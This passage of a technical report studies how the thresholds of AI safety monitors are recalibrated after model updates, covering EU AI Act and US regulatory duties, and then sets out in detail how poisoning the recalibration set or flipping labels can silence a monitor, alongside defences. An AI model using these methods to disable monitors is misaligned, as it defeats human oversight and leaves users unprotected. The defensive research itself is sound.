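Developers and vendors have more data and expertise, and a vendor with many customers may see a new attack before most of them do. But they often know little about how people use their products. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research that found developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them. A vendor may therefore recalibrate carefully for traffic that a particular customer never sees.

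The best reason to involve an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator, is that they need not have a stake in how many alarms the monitor raises. The main obstacle is access to activity logs, which can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent. Contracts with business customers may also block sharing. Outside evaluations are often done only once, as a participant in the NIST workshops pointed out, while a monitor may need recalibrating after every model update.

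These are arguments for dividing control of the steps. Data collection has to stay close to the traffic, and the computation can happen wherever the model runs. Outside involvement makes more sense in setting the target rate and accepting the result, because these decisions affect people beyond the company and require less access to its data.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. If a company builds a hiring tool on someone else's open-weight model and sells the tool, that company is the tool's provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer.

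The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, which gives their providers a reason to avoid such changes.

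These duties usually won't apply to a monitor on a general chatbot. The amended Act defines "safety component" broadly enough to include a part of an AI system meant to prevent risks to health and safety, but a safety component counts as high-risk only in particular settings, such as regulated products that need an outside assessment. The duties are more likely to apply to a monitor that is part of a larger high-risk system.

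Providers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria, and must have a plan for monitoring the system after release. The cases used to choose a threshold plausibly count as validation data. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, report serious incidents, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them. Deployers must also make sure that the input data they control are representative. But input data are what the system processes in use, so this duty doesn't clearly cover a separate set of prompts stored for recalibration. The rules on logs don't clearly require deployers to keep that set either.

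*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system that has already been assessed undergoes a "substantial modification", even if the same deployer keeps using it. According to Recital 128, this includes changes that may affect the system's compliance, such as a new software architecture. Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider planned them in advance and included them in the first assessment.

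Neither text settles whether moving a monitor's threshold counts as a substantial modification. A small change that restores the old false-positive rate probably doesn't, but one that halves the detection rate might. A provider that expects to recalibrate frequently has good reason to describe the procedure in the first assessment, although the exemption may not cover a system that a person updates by hand.

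A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then share technical documents and known failure modes, and give targeted access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A vendor whose monitor forms part of someone else's high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access it will give that system's provider. The agreement could help a customer find out how the vendor recalibrates the monitor. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The amendments add fines for breaking either rule.

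One new rule in the Act affects ordinary content filters sooner, having applied since 2 December 2026. It bans providers from supplying systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless reasonable safeguards prevent this. The regulation lists content classifiers and filters among the possible safeguards, so a provider could break the law if a badly recalibrated filter stopped catching such material. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system in order to make such material, so loosening a filter to reduce complaints would not by itself break it. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify how they must recalibrate a monitor.

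With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. National authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system and to retain data, and can appoint independent experts and auditors. It could use these powers to obtain a recalibration set if the company had kept it.

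### NIST's open questions and the FDA's change plans

AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, is the most direct official treatment in the United States of who should monitor deployed AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The report lists "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among its open questions and assigns no duties.

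Several problems in the report bear on recalibration. Participants wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may drift before someone has to act. They also complained about the lack of reliable labelled data for checking deployed systems. One asked, "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?" These views don't show how common each problem is, but they suggest American companies still have no accepted standard for dividing up the work.

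Regulation of medical devices is more developed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI devices submit a "predetermined change control plan" when they apply to sell a device. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on AI devices two years later. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, sets out how it will carry out and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data and what results an update must achieve. Once the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

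The manufacturer collects the data, runs the computation and decides whether an update has passed. The FDA reviews the rules for that decision before anyone knows the result. This makes it harder for the manufacturer to change the test after a failure, though it could still supply misleading data.

These plans apply only to medical devices, but a company could write one for a chatbot's monitor. For Sandoval and Topcu's loop, a plan could name the labeller, fix the size of the acceptance test, limit the number of attempts, and require every new version to match the original detection rate.

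## Tampering with the recalibration set

Poisoning a recalibration set means adding, altering or deleting entries to put the threshold where the attacker wants it. Resetting the threshold on poisoned data doesn't change the monitor's ranking, but it makes the monitor raise alarms at the wrong score.

Poisoning a monitor's original training data, unlike poisoning its recalibration set, changes how the monitor ranks prompts. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) points out that a classifier trained on bad data can still keep its promised error rate, provided that the calibration data are clean and come from the same source as future cases. A badly trained monitor with a clean recalibration set will therefore flag 1% of harmless prompts, as intended, but catch little harm. Poisoning the recalibration set can stop a well-trained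 monitor from ever raising an alarm, even if it ranks every prompt correctly.

An attacker may also need to alter fewer examples in the recalibration set than in the training set. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on over a million labelled passages, whereas a threshold may depend on 1,000 prompts. The attacker gets another chance each time the deployer recalibrates.

### How ten entries can silence a monitor

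The rule used by the deployer with 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% target lets ten entries reach the threshold. If an attacker adds *m* harmful prompts that all score higher than every harmless one, the set grows to 1,000 + *m* entries, but 1% of that still rounds down to ten for any *m* below 100. The planted prompts take *m* of the ten places, so the threshold rises from the tenth-highest harmless score to the (10 − *m*)th-highest. When *m* reaches ten, the threshold is the lowest planted score, and no harmless prompt reaches it.

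For a set of *N* entries and a target rate α, the rule allows αN alarms. Apart from rounding, the attacker fills all of them when

$$m \ge \alpha N, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{m}{N} \ge \alpha$$

So the share of the set that an attacker needs is the same as the target false-positive rate.

The table uses made-up figures to illustrate this attack. Scores for harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful prompts are also normally distributed, with a mean of 2.5 and the same standard deviation. Each planted prompt scores 5.

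| Planted prompts | Harmless prompts that reach the threshold | Typical threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.33 | 57% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.58 | 47% |
| 8 | 2 | 2.88 | 35% |
| 9 | 1 | 3.09 | 28% |
| 10 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.6% |

The tenth planted prompt does far more damage than any of the first nine. As long as one harmless prompt still reaches the threshold, the threshold can't be higher than that prompt's score. Once the tenth is added, the threshold is limited only by how high the attacker's own prompts score.

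A stricter target makes the attack easier. In a set of 1,000 prompts, an attacker must plant 50 to silence a monitor with a 5% target, but only one if the target is 0.1%. The lower target is realistic, since Anthropic's researchers used 0.1% for one of their classifiers. A larger set raises the number of prompts the attacker must plant, but not the share. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* used 10,000 prompts from a public chat dataset and tried targets from 0.1% to 10%, so an attacker would need to plant between 10 and 1,000 prompts. Enlarging the set helps against an insider who can slip in only a few prompts, but not against someone who controls a fixed share of the traffic the set is drawn from.

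Low-scoring entries have much less effect, as a formula from Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, makes clear. They study detectors for unusual cases, such as fraudulent payments, whose reference set should contain only ordinary cases but has some unusual ones mixed in. For a rule very close to the deployer's, with *n*₀ ordinary cases and *n*₁ unusual ones in the set, the false-positive rate is at most

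$$\alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F)$$

where *F* is the expected share of the unusual cases that score no higher than the threshold. Adding five entries above the threshold (*F* = 0) to 1,000 harmless ones cuts the limit from 1% to about 0.5%, in line with the table. Adding five entries below it (*F* = 1) raises the limit only to 1.005%. At a 1% target, then, a high-scoring entry moves the limit 99 times as far as a low-scoring one.

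### A test on real probes

Shire and Kim tried this attack on the nine cells in the first half of their study. They assumed an attacker who knows the probe and its threshold and controls part of the recalibration set, either as its supplier or as an insider. The attacker picks the existing harmful prompts that the probe scores highest after the model update, and writes no new ones.

The re-set probes caught between 35% and 72% of harmful prompts when the set of 1,000 prompts was clean, but only 0.6% to 1.7% when it contained ten bad entries. Five bad entries were enough to lower detection by at least 10 percentage points in four of the nine cells. Results were similar with stored harmless prompts and with fresh ones from the same source.

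The other repairs needed more poison:

| Repair | Share of bad entries that first cost 10 points of detection | Detection rate under heavier poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold re-set on harmless prompts | 0.5% in four cells, 1% in five | 0.6–1.7% with 1% bad entries |
| Quantile transfer on traffic that is 1% harmful | 1% in all nine cells | 0.9–1.8% with 2% bad entries |
| New averages and spreads from the same traffic | 10% on one dataset, 25% on the other | not reported |

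Quantile transfer tolerates slightly more tampering because it allows more entries to reach the threshold. In 1,000 prompts of traffic, about ten harmless prompts and four to seven of the ten harmful ones reached the old threshold, and the method keeps that total the same on the new model. The attacker therefore needs about 14 to 17 bad entries to take up that total, instead of ten. With 1% bad entries, the monitor still caught 15% to 49% of harmful prompts.

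Realignment, which maps the new model's activations back to the old ones, was even harder to poison. With up to 1% bad entries, the false-positive rate doubled or halved in only 5 of 162 tests. But neither realignment nor new averages from live traffic reliably restore the false-positive rate. The re-set does, but it is the easiest repair to ruin with a few planted prompts.

Planted prompts raise the average score of the set, but a model update also shifts the scores. In 22 of 36 combinations of cell and repair, Shire and Kim's check on the average and spread gave a warning even on the clean set, so the deployer could not have taken a warning as evidence of tampering.

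Much of this result is arithmetic. Shire and Kim had worked out beforehand that about ten high-scoring entries would put the threshold above every harmless prompt, and they say this prediction follows from the definitions. The experiment also showed that suitable prompts are easy to find, since in all nine cells, public datasets contained harmful prompts that scored high enough to have this effect.

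The experiment used only sets of 1,000 prompts, so the claim that a set of 10,000 would need about 100 bad entries is based only on the calculation. Shire and Kim also assumed that the attacker could write to the set, and did not show that anyone has such access to a deployed system. A supplier or insider may have it, but an ordinary user can add entries only if the deployer draws the set from live traffic and nobody removes the harmful prompts. On the other hand, attackers who write new prompts for the purpose might do better, which Shire and Kim did not test. They cite earlier work that demonstrated data poisoning against the update loop of jailbreak classifiers, which detect prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

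### Slow tampering with a monitor that keeps learning

Some detectors update themselves after every new case instead of waiting for an engineer to recalibrate them. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) worked out how much effort it takes to corrupt a simple detector of this kind, which computer security systems use to spot unusual network traffic. The detector represents each case as a point and uses the average of past points as its centre. It raises an alarm when a new point lies further from the centre than a fixed radius, and otherwise adds the point to the average.

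The attacker wants to get a particular malicious point past the detector. Sending it immediately would set off an alarm, so the attacker first sends points just inside the radius, on the side nearest the malicious point. Each one moves the centre slightly towards the malicious point, until that point lies within the radius. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector and its current state but cannot change data already in it.

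How many points this takes depends on the detector's memory. Let *n* be the number of points in the average at the start, and *D* the distance that the centre must move, measured in radii. If the detector keeps every point it has ever accepted, the attacker needs at least

$$i = n\,(e^{D}-1)$$

points. If it keeps the number of points fixed at *n*, discarding old data as new data arrive, the attacker needs only *i = nD*. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the numbers are:

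| Distance to move the centre | Detector that keeps everything | Detector with a fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

If the detector keeps every old point, an attacker needs a very large number of new points to shift it far, because each one counts for less than the one before. But keeping every point stops the detector from adapting to legitimate changes in traffic, which is the reason for updating it. Kloft and Laskov also considered discarding whichever old point most resembles the new one, hoping to keep the data varied. In simulations, the attacker still made steady progress, and for data with many dimensions that progress was faster than against a detector that discards an average point.

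These numbers assume that all the new data come from the attacker. If the attacker supplies a share ν of them, the expected movement of the centre cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts, because honest points keep pulling the centre back. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move it about a ninth of a radius on average, and needs half the traffic to move it a full radius. The proof assumes that the honest traffic doesn't change and that the detector always accepts it. In practice, a displaced detector starts to reject honest points, and an operator can limit the attacker further by stopping the learning when these false alarms increase. The bounds were accurate in tests on real web traffic and real attacks.

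The cap of ν/(1 − ν) limits the damage to detectors built on averages, but it does not apply to a threshold set by the highest scores. An attacker who supplies 1% of the data can move an average by about a hundredth of a radius. The same 1% can silence a monitor with a 1% target if the planted prompts score high enough and the deployer sets the threshold from recent traffic without removing harmful prompts. The attacker can corrupt such a threshold all at once, though doing it gradually may help avoid notice. If the attacker adds one planted prompt at each recalibration, the detection rate falls only slightly each time until the tenth recalibration.

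### Tampering that causes too many alarms

An attacker can also disable a monitor by making it raise so many false alarms that people switch it off. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter that learns which words are typical of spam. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail it receives.

An attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. The organisation correctly labels these emails as spam, and its filter learns to treat the words in them as signs of spam. In one version, the emails contained the 90,000 most common words from a collection of online discussion groups. When they made up 1% of the training emails, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter on. The 1% figure somewhat understates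 the scale of the attack because the emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

The first of the researchers' two defences measured how much each new email harmed the filter's accuracy and left the harmful ones out of training. In a small trial, it caught every attack email of this kind without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against a narrower attack that aimed to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid, because that attack did little to reduce the filter's accuracy on the test mail.

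The second defence recomputed the filter's thresholds from the data. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but almost all spam moved into the "unsure" category, even when attack emails were only 1% of the total. New thresholds cannot repair the filter's ranking of emails, which the attack had damaged.

A monitor that only has its threshold reset is harder to overload this way. Doubling a 1% false-positive rate would take 1,000 extra low-scoring prompts, as many as the set already holds. An insider who can delete entries has a much easier job, because removing the fifty highest-scoring prompts lowers the threshold to what was the 59th-highest score and raises the false-positive rate to about 5.9%.

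People quickly notice an attack that increases the number of alarms. But a deployer under pressure from angry users may do what the attacker wants and turn the monitor off or raise its threshold without finding out why the alarms increased.

### Limiting how far the threshold can move

The simplest defence is to reject any recalibration that moves the threshold by more than a set amount. This takes almost no resources to run and would stop the crudest attacks, such as the one that raised the threshold from 3.09 to 5.00 in the first table.

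The limit on threshold increases is hard to choose because legitimate model updates also move scores a long way. In the earlier bell-curve example, the update raised the average harmless score to 1 and the spread to 1.2, which moved the correct threshold for a 1% target from 2.33 to 3.79. The limit therefore has to allow a rise of about 1.5, and an attacker could use that same allowance when the model has not changed. Raising the threshold by 1.5 would cut the detection rate in the first table from 57% to about 9%, and a second increase of the same size at the next recalibration would bring it close to zero.

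*ConfGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, describes a similar weakness. The monitor predicts a range of acceptable values at each step. Its predictions were poor on noisy or abruptly changing data, so the range was wide enough for an attacker to change the values substantially without setting off an alarm.

A deployer can stop an attacker from shifting the threshold in many small steps by limiting how far it can move in total from the last trusted value. But a model update changes the scale of the scores, so the new threshold can no longer be compared directly with the old one. Limiting how far the detection rate can fall avoids this problem, though it requires labelled harmful prompts that the attacker has not seen.

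### Planning for a fixed number of bad entries

Another approach is to assume that an attacker has corrupted at most *k* entries and choose a threshold that is safe even in the worst case. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) does this for image classifiers that give a set of possible labels instead of a single one. A threshold, calibrated on labelled images, determines which labels go into the set, so that the set contains the true label about 90% of the time. The method searches through every way *k* entries could have been altered and picks the most cautious threshold. This takes a few minutes with small calibration sets.

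In tests with 100 to 150 calibration images, changing one label reduced the share of prediction sets that contained the true label from 89.7% to 87.2%. The cautious threshold restored the share to 90.0%, but the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58, making the answers less precise.

Their guarantee protects true labels from being left out, which for a safety monitor would mean protecting harmless prompts from false alarms. A deployer more worried about missed harm needs a bound in the other direction, which is easy to work out when re-setting a threshold. If up to ten entries may be planted, the worst case is that they hold the top ten places. The deployer can skip those places and use the twentieth-highest score instead of the tenth. With ten or fewer planted prompts, the monitor will then catch at least as much harm as it would have with a clean set.

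Skipping the highest scores causes more false alarms. If nobody has tampered with the set, using the twentieth-highest score doubles the false-positive rate to 2%. With a 0.1% target, skipping ten places moves the threshold from the highest score to the eleventh-highest and produces eleven times as many false alarms. Someone also has to guess *k*, and an attacker who plants twenty prompts instead of ten can still silence the monitor.

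### Splitting the set and voting

Scholten and Günnemann note that Zargarbashi and colleagues' method does not cover attackers who add or delete entries. Their own method covers these attacks by dividing the calibration data into separate parts, computing a threshold from each, and deciding which labels to include by a vote across the parts. One planted entry can affect only one part, so it can change only one vote.

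With 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts and a 90% coverage target, over 93% of the prediction sets were provably safe from losing a label when four calibration images were corrupted. Over 87% were provably safe from gaining a label even when fifteen were corrupted. Guarding against corruption of the original training data was much harder. With that data split into 100 parts, only a little over 34% of the prediction sets were provably safe from losing a label when four training images were corrupted.

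Splitting the calibration set into *k* parts requires at least *k*(1/α − 1) cases, where α is the target error rate. At the 10% rate used in the experiments, 22 parts require only 198 cases. At 1%, each part requires 99 cases, so 1,000 prompts allow ten parts. At 0.1%, each part requires 999 cases, so 1,000 prompts are too few to split.

Even splitting the recalibration set into ten parts would not make the monitor harder to silence. Each part would have 100 prompts and one permitted alarm, so an attacker could control it with a single planted prompt. Under Scholten and Günnemann's voting rule, the monitor would raise an alarm when at least two parts voted for one, so the attacker would need nine planted prompts to control nine parts. A simple majority vote would take five or six, compared with ten for the undivided set. Voting is more useful for proving that most individual decisions would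 survive a smaller attack.

### Reading the highest-scoring entries

Planted prompts must score near the top of the set to raise the threshold much, so the deployer can look for them there. Deleting the top-scoring prompts without reading them is a mistake, as Bashari and colleagues explain, because it also removes ordinary cases that happen to score high. The threshold then drops too far and false alarms exceed the target.

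One proposed defense is to have people label the highest-scoring entries in the recalibration set, for example the top 50, and remove only those that don't belong. In experiments on real datasets, this recovered much of the lost detection without pushing false alarms above the target. It helped most when the target was strict and the set contained few bad entries. The supporting theory assumes the bad entries got there by accident, so it doesn't directly cover an attacker who chooses them.

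A deployer with 1,000 prompts would need a slightly different procedure to deal with planted harmful ones. A reviewer reads the entries at or above the new threshold, removes any that are harmful, recomputes the threshold and reads whatever now reaches it. The reviewer stops when every entry at or above the threshold is harmless. If an attacker has planted ten prompts, the reviewer reads about twenty entries. Any planted prompts left below the threshold have almost no effect on it. The reviewer has to repeat the process after each model update, because the new model may give the highest scores to different prompts.

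This defence requires the fewest resources of those described here and adds no false alarms. Its main weakness is that a reviewer cannot detect deleted entries unless the deployer has a trustworthy record of what the set originally contained. It also depends on the reviewer judging each prompt correctly and on nobody changing the labels afterwards.

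## False and mistaken labels

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol would kill an adult who weighs 50 kg. A hospital that provides the chatbot to its nurses would label this prompt harmless, because nurses need the answer to treat overdoses. A school would label it harmful, because a pupil who asks may be at risk of suicide. Both labels are correct, because the two organisations have different policies and each followed its own.

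A hospital reviewer who misreads a harmless prompt and marks it harmful makes an honest mistake. In label flipping, an attacker deliberately supplies false labels or changes true ones. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues explain in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that flipping is harder to withstand than random error because the attacker can pick the labels that matter most to the learning algorithm.

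Honest errors, disagreements and deliberate label flipping look the same in a data file, but they need different remedies. Better labellers reduce errors, a clearer policy settles disagreements, and restricting who can write labels makes flipping harder.

### Ten wrong labels and a threshold

Suppose a deployer labels 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, but mislabels ten of the harmful ones as harmless. It then sets the threshold using the prompts labelled harmless. Scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier example of planted prompts, with an average of 0 for harmless prompts, 2.5 for harmful ones and a spread of 1 for both. The set used for the threshold now has 1,010 prompts, and a 1% target still allows ten of them to reach the threshold. The damage depends on which ten harmful prompts were mislabelled.

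| Harmful prompts labelled harmless | Typical threshold | True detection rate | Detection rate measured on the prompts still labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 57% | 57% |
| Ten at random | 2.56 | 48% | 48% |
| The ten highest-scoring | 3.79 | 10% | 0% |
| The ten lowest-scoring | 2.33 | 57% | 63% |

Random errors lower the monitor's detection rate by nine percentage points. An attacker who flips the labels on the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts does much more damage, but can't raise the threshold above the scores of prompts already in the file. With 1,000 harmful prompts to choose from instead of 100, those ten would be the top 1%, and detection would fall to about 1%. The deployer can easily spot this attack by measuring detection on the remaining harmful prompts, since none of them reaches the new threshold.

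The error in the last row is harder to notice. The threshold is correct, but ten of the harmful prompts that the monitor misses are missing from the test, so the monitor looks better than it is.

The opposite mistake, labelling harmless prompts harmful, has the same effect on the threshold as deleting them.

### When the weights depend on the labels

False labels in a refit can change the direction a probe uses to detect harm. Suppose a probe reads only two activations, and the deployer has 50 hacking requests with activations (4, 0), 50 fraud requests with (0, 4) and 100 harmless prompts with (0, 0). One simple way to fit the weights is to subtract the average activations of the cases labelled harmless from the average of those labelled harmful.

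| Fraud requests labelled harmless | Weights | Score for hacking | Score for fraud | Score for harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | (2.5, 0.83) | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 40 | (3.33, −0.48) | 13.3 | −1.9 | 0 |

After 40 label flips, the monitor scores fraud prompts below harmless ones, so any threshold low enough to catch fraud also flags every harmless prompt. The true AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.5, because half the harmful cases now rank below all the harmless ones. But if the deployer calculates AUROC with the false labels, the result is 0.86.

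The attacker had to flip a fifth of all the labels, compared with fewer than 1% in the threshold example. But the attack disables the monitor for one kind of harm and not for hacking, so a test containing only hacking requests would not reveal the problem. Real activations are messier than these, and a real refit would use more of them, but the weights would change for the same reason.

### False votes in webmail

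The best field evidence of attacks on labels comes from email. Webmail providers ask users to vote on whether messages are spam, and use the votes to update their filters. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) found that spammers were using bots to control many compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, a practice it called vote gaming. The false votes let spammers keep sending from the same addresses for longer.

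A study of four months of users' votes on spam at a large webmail provider produced a clustering method, which groups accounts that behave alike. The method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%, and was nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods then used to find accounts that sent spam. Spammers already had the means to cast false votes on a large scale. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) reports that networks of hijacked computers sent over 90% of spam at the time.

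Gmail faced the same tactic several years later. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes advanced spam groups regularly reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't give the number of false reports or say whether any attempt weakened the filter. People also falsely reported legitimate content to get it penalised, sometimes to hurt a competitor.

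Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. Before releasing a retrained classifier, the operator should run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and test it on a curated set of attacks and normal content. User reports alone should never trigger a penalty.

The security company Kaspersky tested similar checks on its own spam filter. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes an attack in which every label was correct. The filter trained on automatic verdicts from Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine. The researchers simulated an attacker who sends obvious spam with technical headers copied from a rival company's emails. The engine correctly labels these messages as spam, and the filter learns to distrust the headers.

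Once the attacker's messages exceeded 5% of the training data, the filter had a strong tendency to quarantine the company's real mail, but its precision and recall on test data hardly changed. Reaching 5% of a training set of 100 million would take over five million messages, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect. But when the researchers added a timestamp matching the filter's release date, 0.1% was enough. Standard statistical tests either flagged trivial differences between clean versions of the filter or missed the attack. The researchers did better by measuring the distance between the old and new filters' score distributions on legitimate mail and comparing it with the usual distance between clean versions. This caught most of the attacks but missed one that used a timestamp set a year ahead.

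No published report from 2025 or 2026 appears to document a comparable campaign against feedback used to tune an AI monitor. This may be because few companies let users' votes affect their monitors, or because companies that were attacked have not disclosed it. The email cases show that attackers will falsify labels on a large scale when they benefit from it, and a user who wants help with a forbidden task has a reason to report each blocked request as a false alarm.

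### From attacks to guarantees

Much of the early research on label flipping concerned support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, worked out which labels an attacker should flip when the number of flips is limited, and significantly degraded the classifiers they attacked. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, improved on this attack and added others. Finding the best set of flips takes too much computation, so they used approximate methods. One searches for false labels that a retrained classifier will fit well but the original classifier fits badly. The retrained classifier then makes few errors on the corrupted data, so its owner has little reason to suspect it.

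These attacks show the worst case, in which the attacker knows the system and all its training data. Xiao and colleagues also describe realistic ways to falsify labels. For example, an attacker can open an account protected by the same spam filter as the victim's and mislabel email there, or give false answers when users are asked to check a malware detector's decisions.

Defenders used to look for suspicious labels and remove or correct them, but strong attackers could evade this. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead built a classifier that guarantees each prediction would stay the same if an attacker had changed up to a certain number of training labels. Their method applies to linear classifiers on fixed features, so it could suit a linear probe.

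Imagine retraining the classifier many times, each time after flipping every label at random with probability *q*, and letting the results vote. If a share *p* of these classifiers agree on a case, then in the simplest version of the proof no attacker can change the verdict with *r* flips or fewer, where

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)}$$

With *q* at 0.3, a verdict is safe against four flipped labels if 99% of the classifiers agree, and against 18 if all but one in a million agree. Because a linear classifier's output is a weighted sum of the training labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues can calculate a safe lower limit for *p* directly, without training all these classifiers.

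The test used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Without the defence, an attacker could change over 99% of the test verdicts by flipping at most 23 training labels (1.3%) for each, choosing different labels for each test image. With the defence, 81.3% of verdicts were correct and provably safe from the same number of flips. The defence can reduce accuracy on clean data, which fell from 99.1% to 94.5% on a set of handwritten digits.

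*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first exact certificate against flipped labels for neural networks. It gives the true number of flips a verdict can survive instead of a cautious estimate, but the calculation was practical for only a few hundred training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made it fast enough for standard image datasets. When training is restricted strongly enough, each training label adds a fixed amount to the verdict or subtracts one. The worst attack is then to flip the most influential labels first, so the method can count how many of those flips it takes to change the verdict.

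On 50,000 training images, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method could still certify some correct verdicts after 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. An older method certified none beyond 500 flips. It applies the split-and-vote defence described earlier to training data, with a separate classifier for each part, and cautiously assumes that a single flip always changes a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips it takes to change each classifier's vote. They found that splitting the data into many parts can weaken the guarantee. In one test, half of the correctly classified images were safe from 219 flips with 10 parts, but from only 173 with 1,000 parts. Their certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which real networks approximate.

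These methods protect a monitor better when it is refit than when its threshold is reset. They limit how much false labels can change a classifier's verdicts, but they assume that only the labels are false, and they don't cover a threshold computed later from mislabelled prompts.

### AI models as labellers

Companies increasingly have the option of using a language model to label recalibration data, which is faster and cheaper than paying people. In Sandoval and Topcu's maintenance loop, GPT-5-Nano supplied all the labels. The researchers compared it with the human labels in two public datasets:

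| Dataset | Prompt-and-reply pairs | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16,422 | 91.95% | 0.838 |
| WildGuardMix | 11,708 | 92.98% | 0.766 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two labellers agree on a share *p*ₒ of cases, and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters for safety data because harmful cases are often rare. In traffic that is 1% harmful, a labeller who calls everything harmless agrees with a perfect labeller 99% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

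Chance agreement also explains why WildGuardMix has higher agreement but lower kappa than PKU-SafeRLHF. The agreement and kappa figures imply that chance agreement was about 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 70% on WildGuardMix. Two labellers would reach 70% by chance if each called about 18% of the pairs unsafe.

Both kappas are fairly high, but the model and the human labels still disagreed on 7% to 8% of cases, and a threshold may depend on only ten prompts in a thousand. Kappa also doesn't show which way the disagreements went, which matters because labelling harmless prompts as harmful tends to lower the threshold, while labelling harmful prompts as harmless tends to raise it. Some of the disagreements may not be errors, because GPT-5-Nano applied the study's own policy, while the human labellers followed the datasets' rules.

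A monitor corrected with one labeller's judgements tends to agree with other labellers about as often as that labeller does. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano's labels to correct three classifiers on two datasets. Agreement with the human labels rose in four of the six combinations, with the largest rise for Beaver, a weak classifier, from 81.3% to 91.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF. It fell in the two where the classifier had started out agreeing with the human labels more often than GPT-5-Nano did. At least as measured against the human labels, an AI labeller can therefore improve a weak monitor but worsen a good one. Cases where GPT-5-Nano disagreed with the human labels made up a smaller share of the corrected verdicts than of all the verdicts it disputed, so the corrections weren't just copying those disagreements.

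Errors that the labeller shares with the monitor are worse than random ones. Suppose both fail to recognise harmful requests written as fiction. The monitor gives these requests low scores and the labeller marks them harmless, as in the last row of the first table, so the measured detection rate goes up. A refit then trains the monitor to treat such requests as safe, much as the false labels did with fraud. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors on a refit, but not the effect of shared ones. The danger is probably greatest when the labeller and the monitor come from the same model family or learnt from the same data, though Sandoval and Topcu did not test this.

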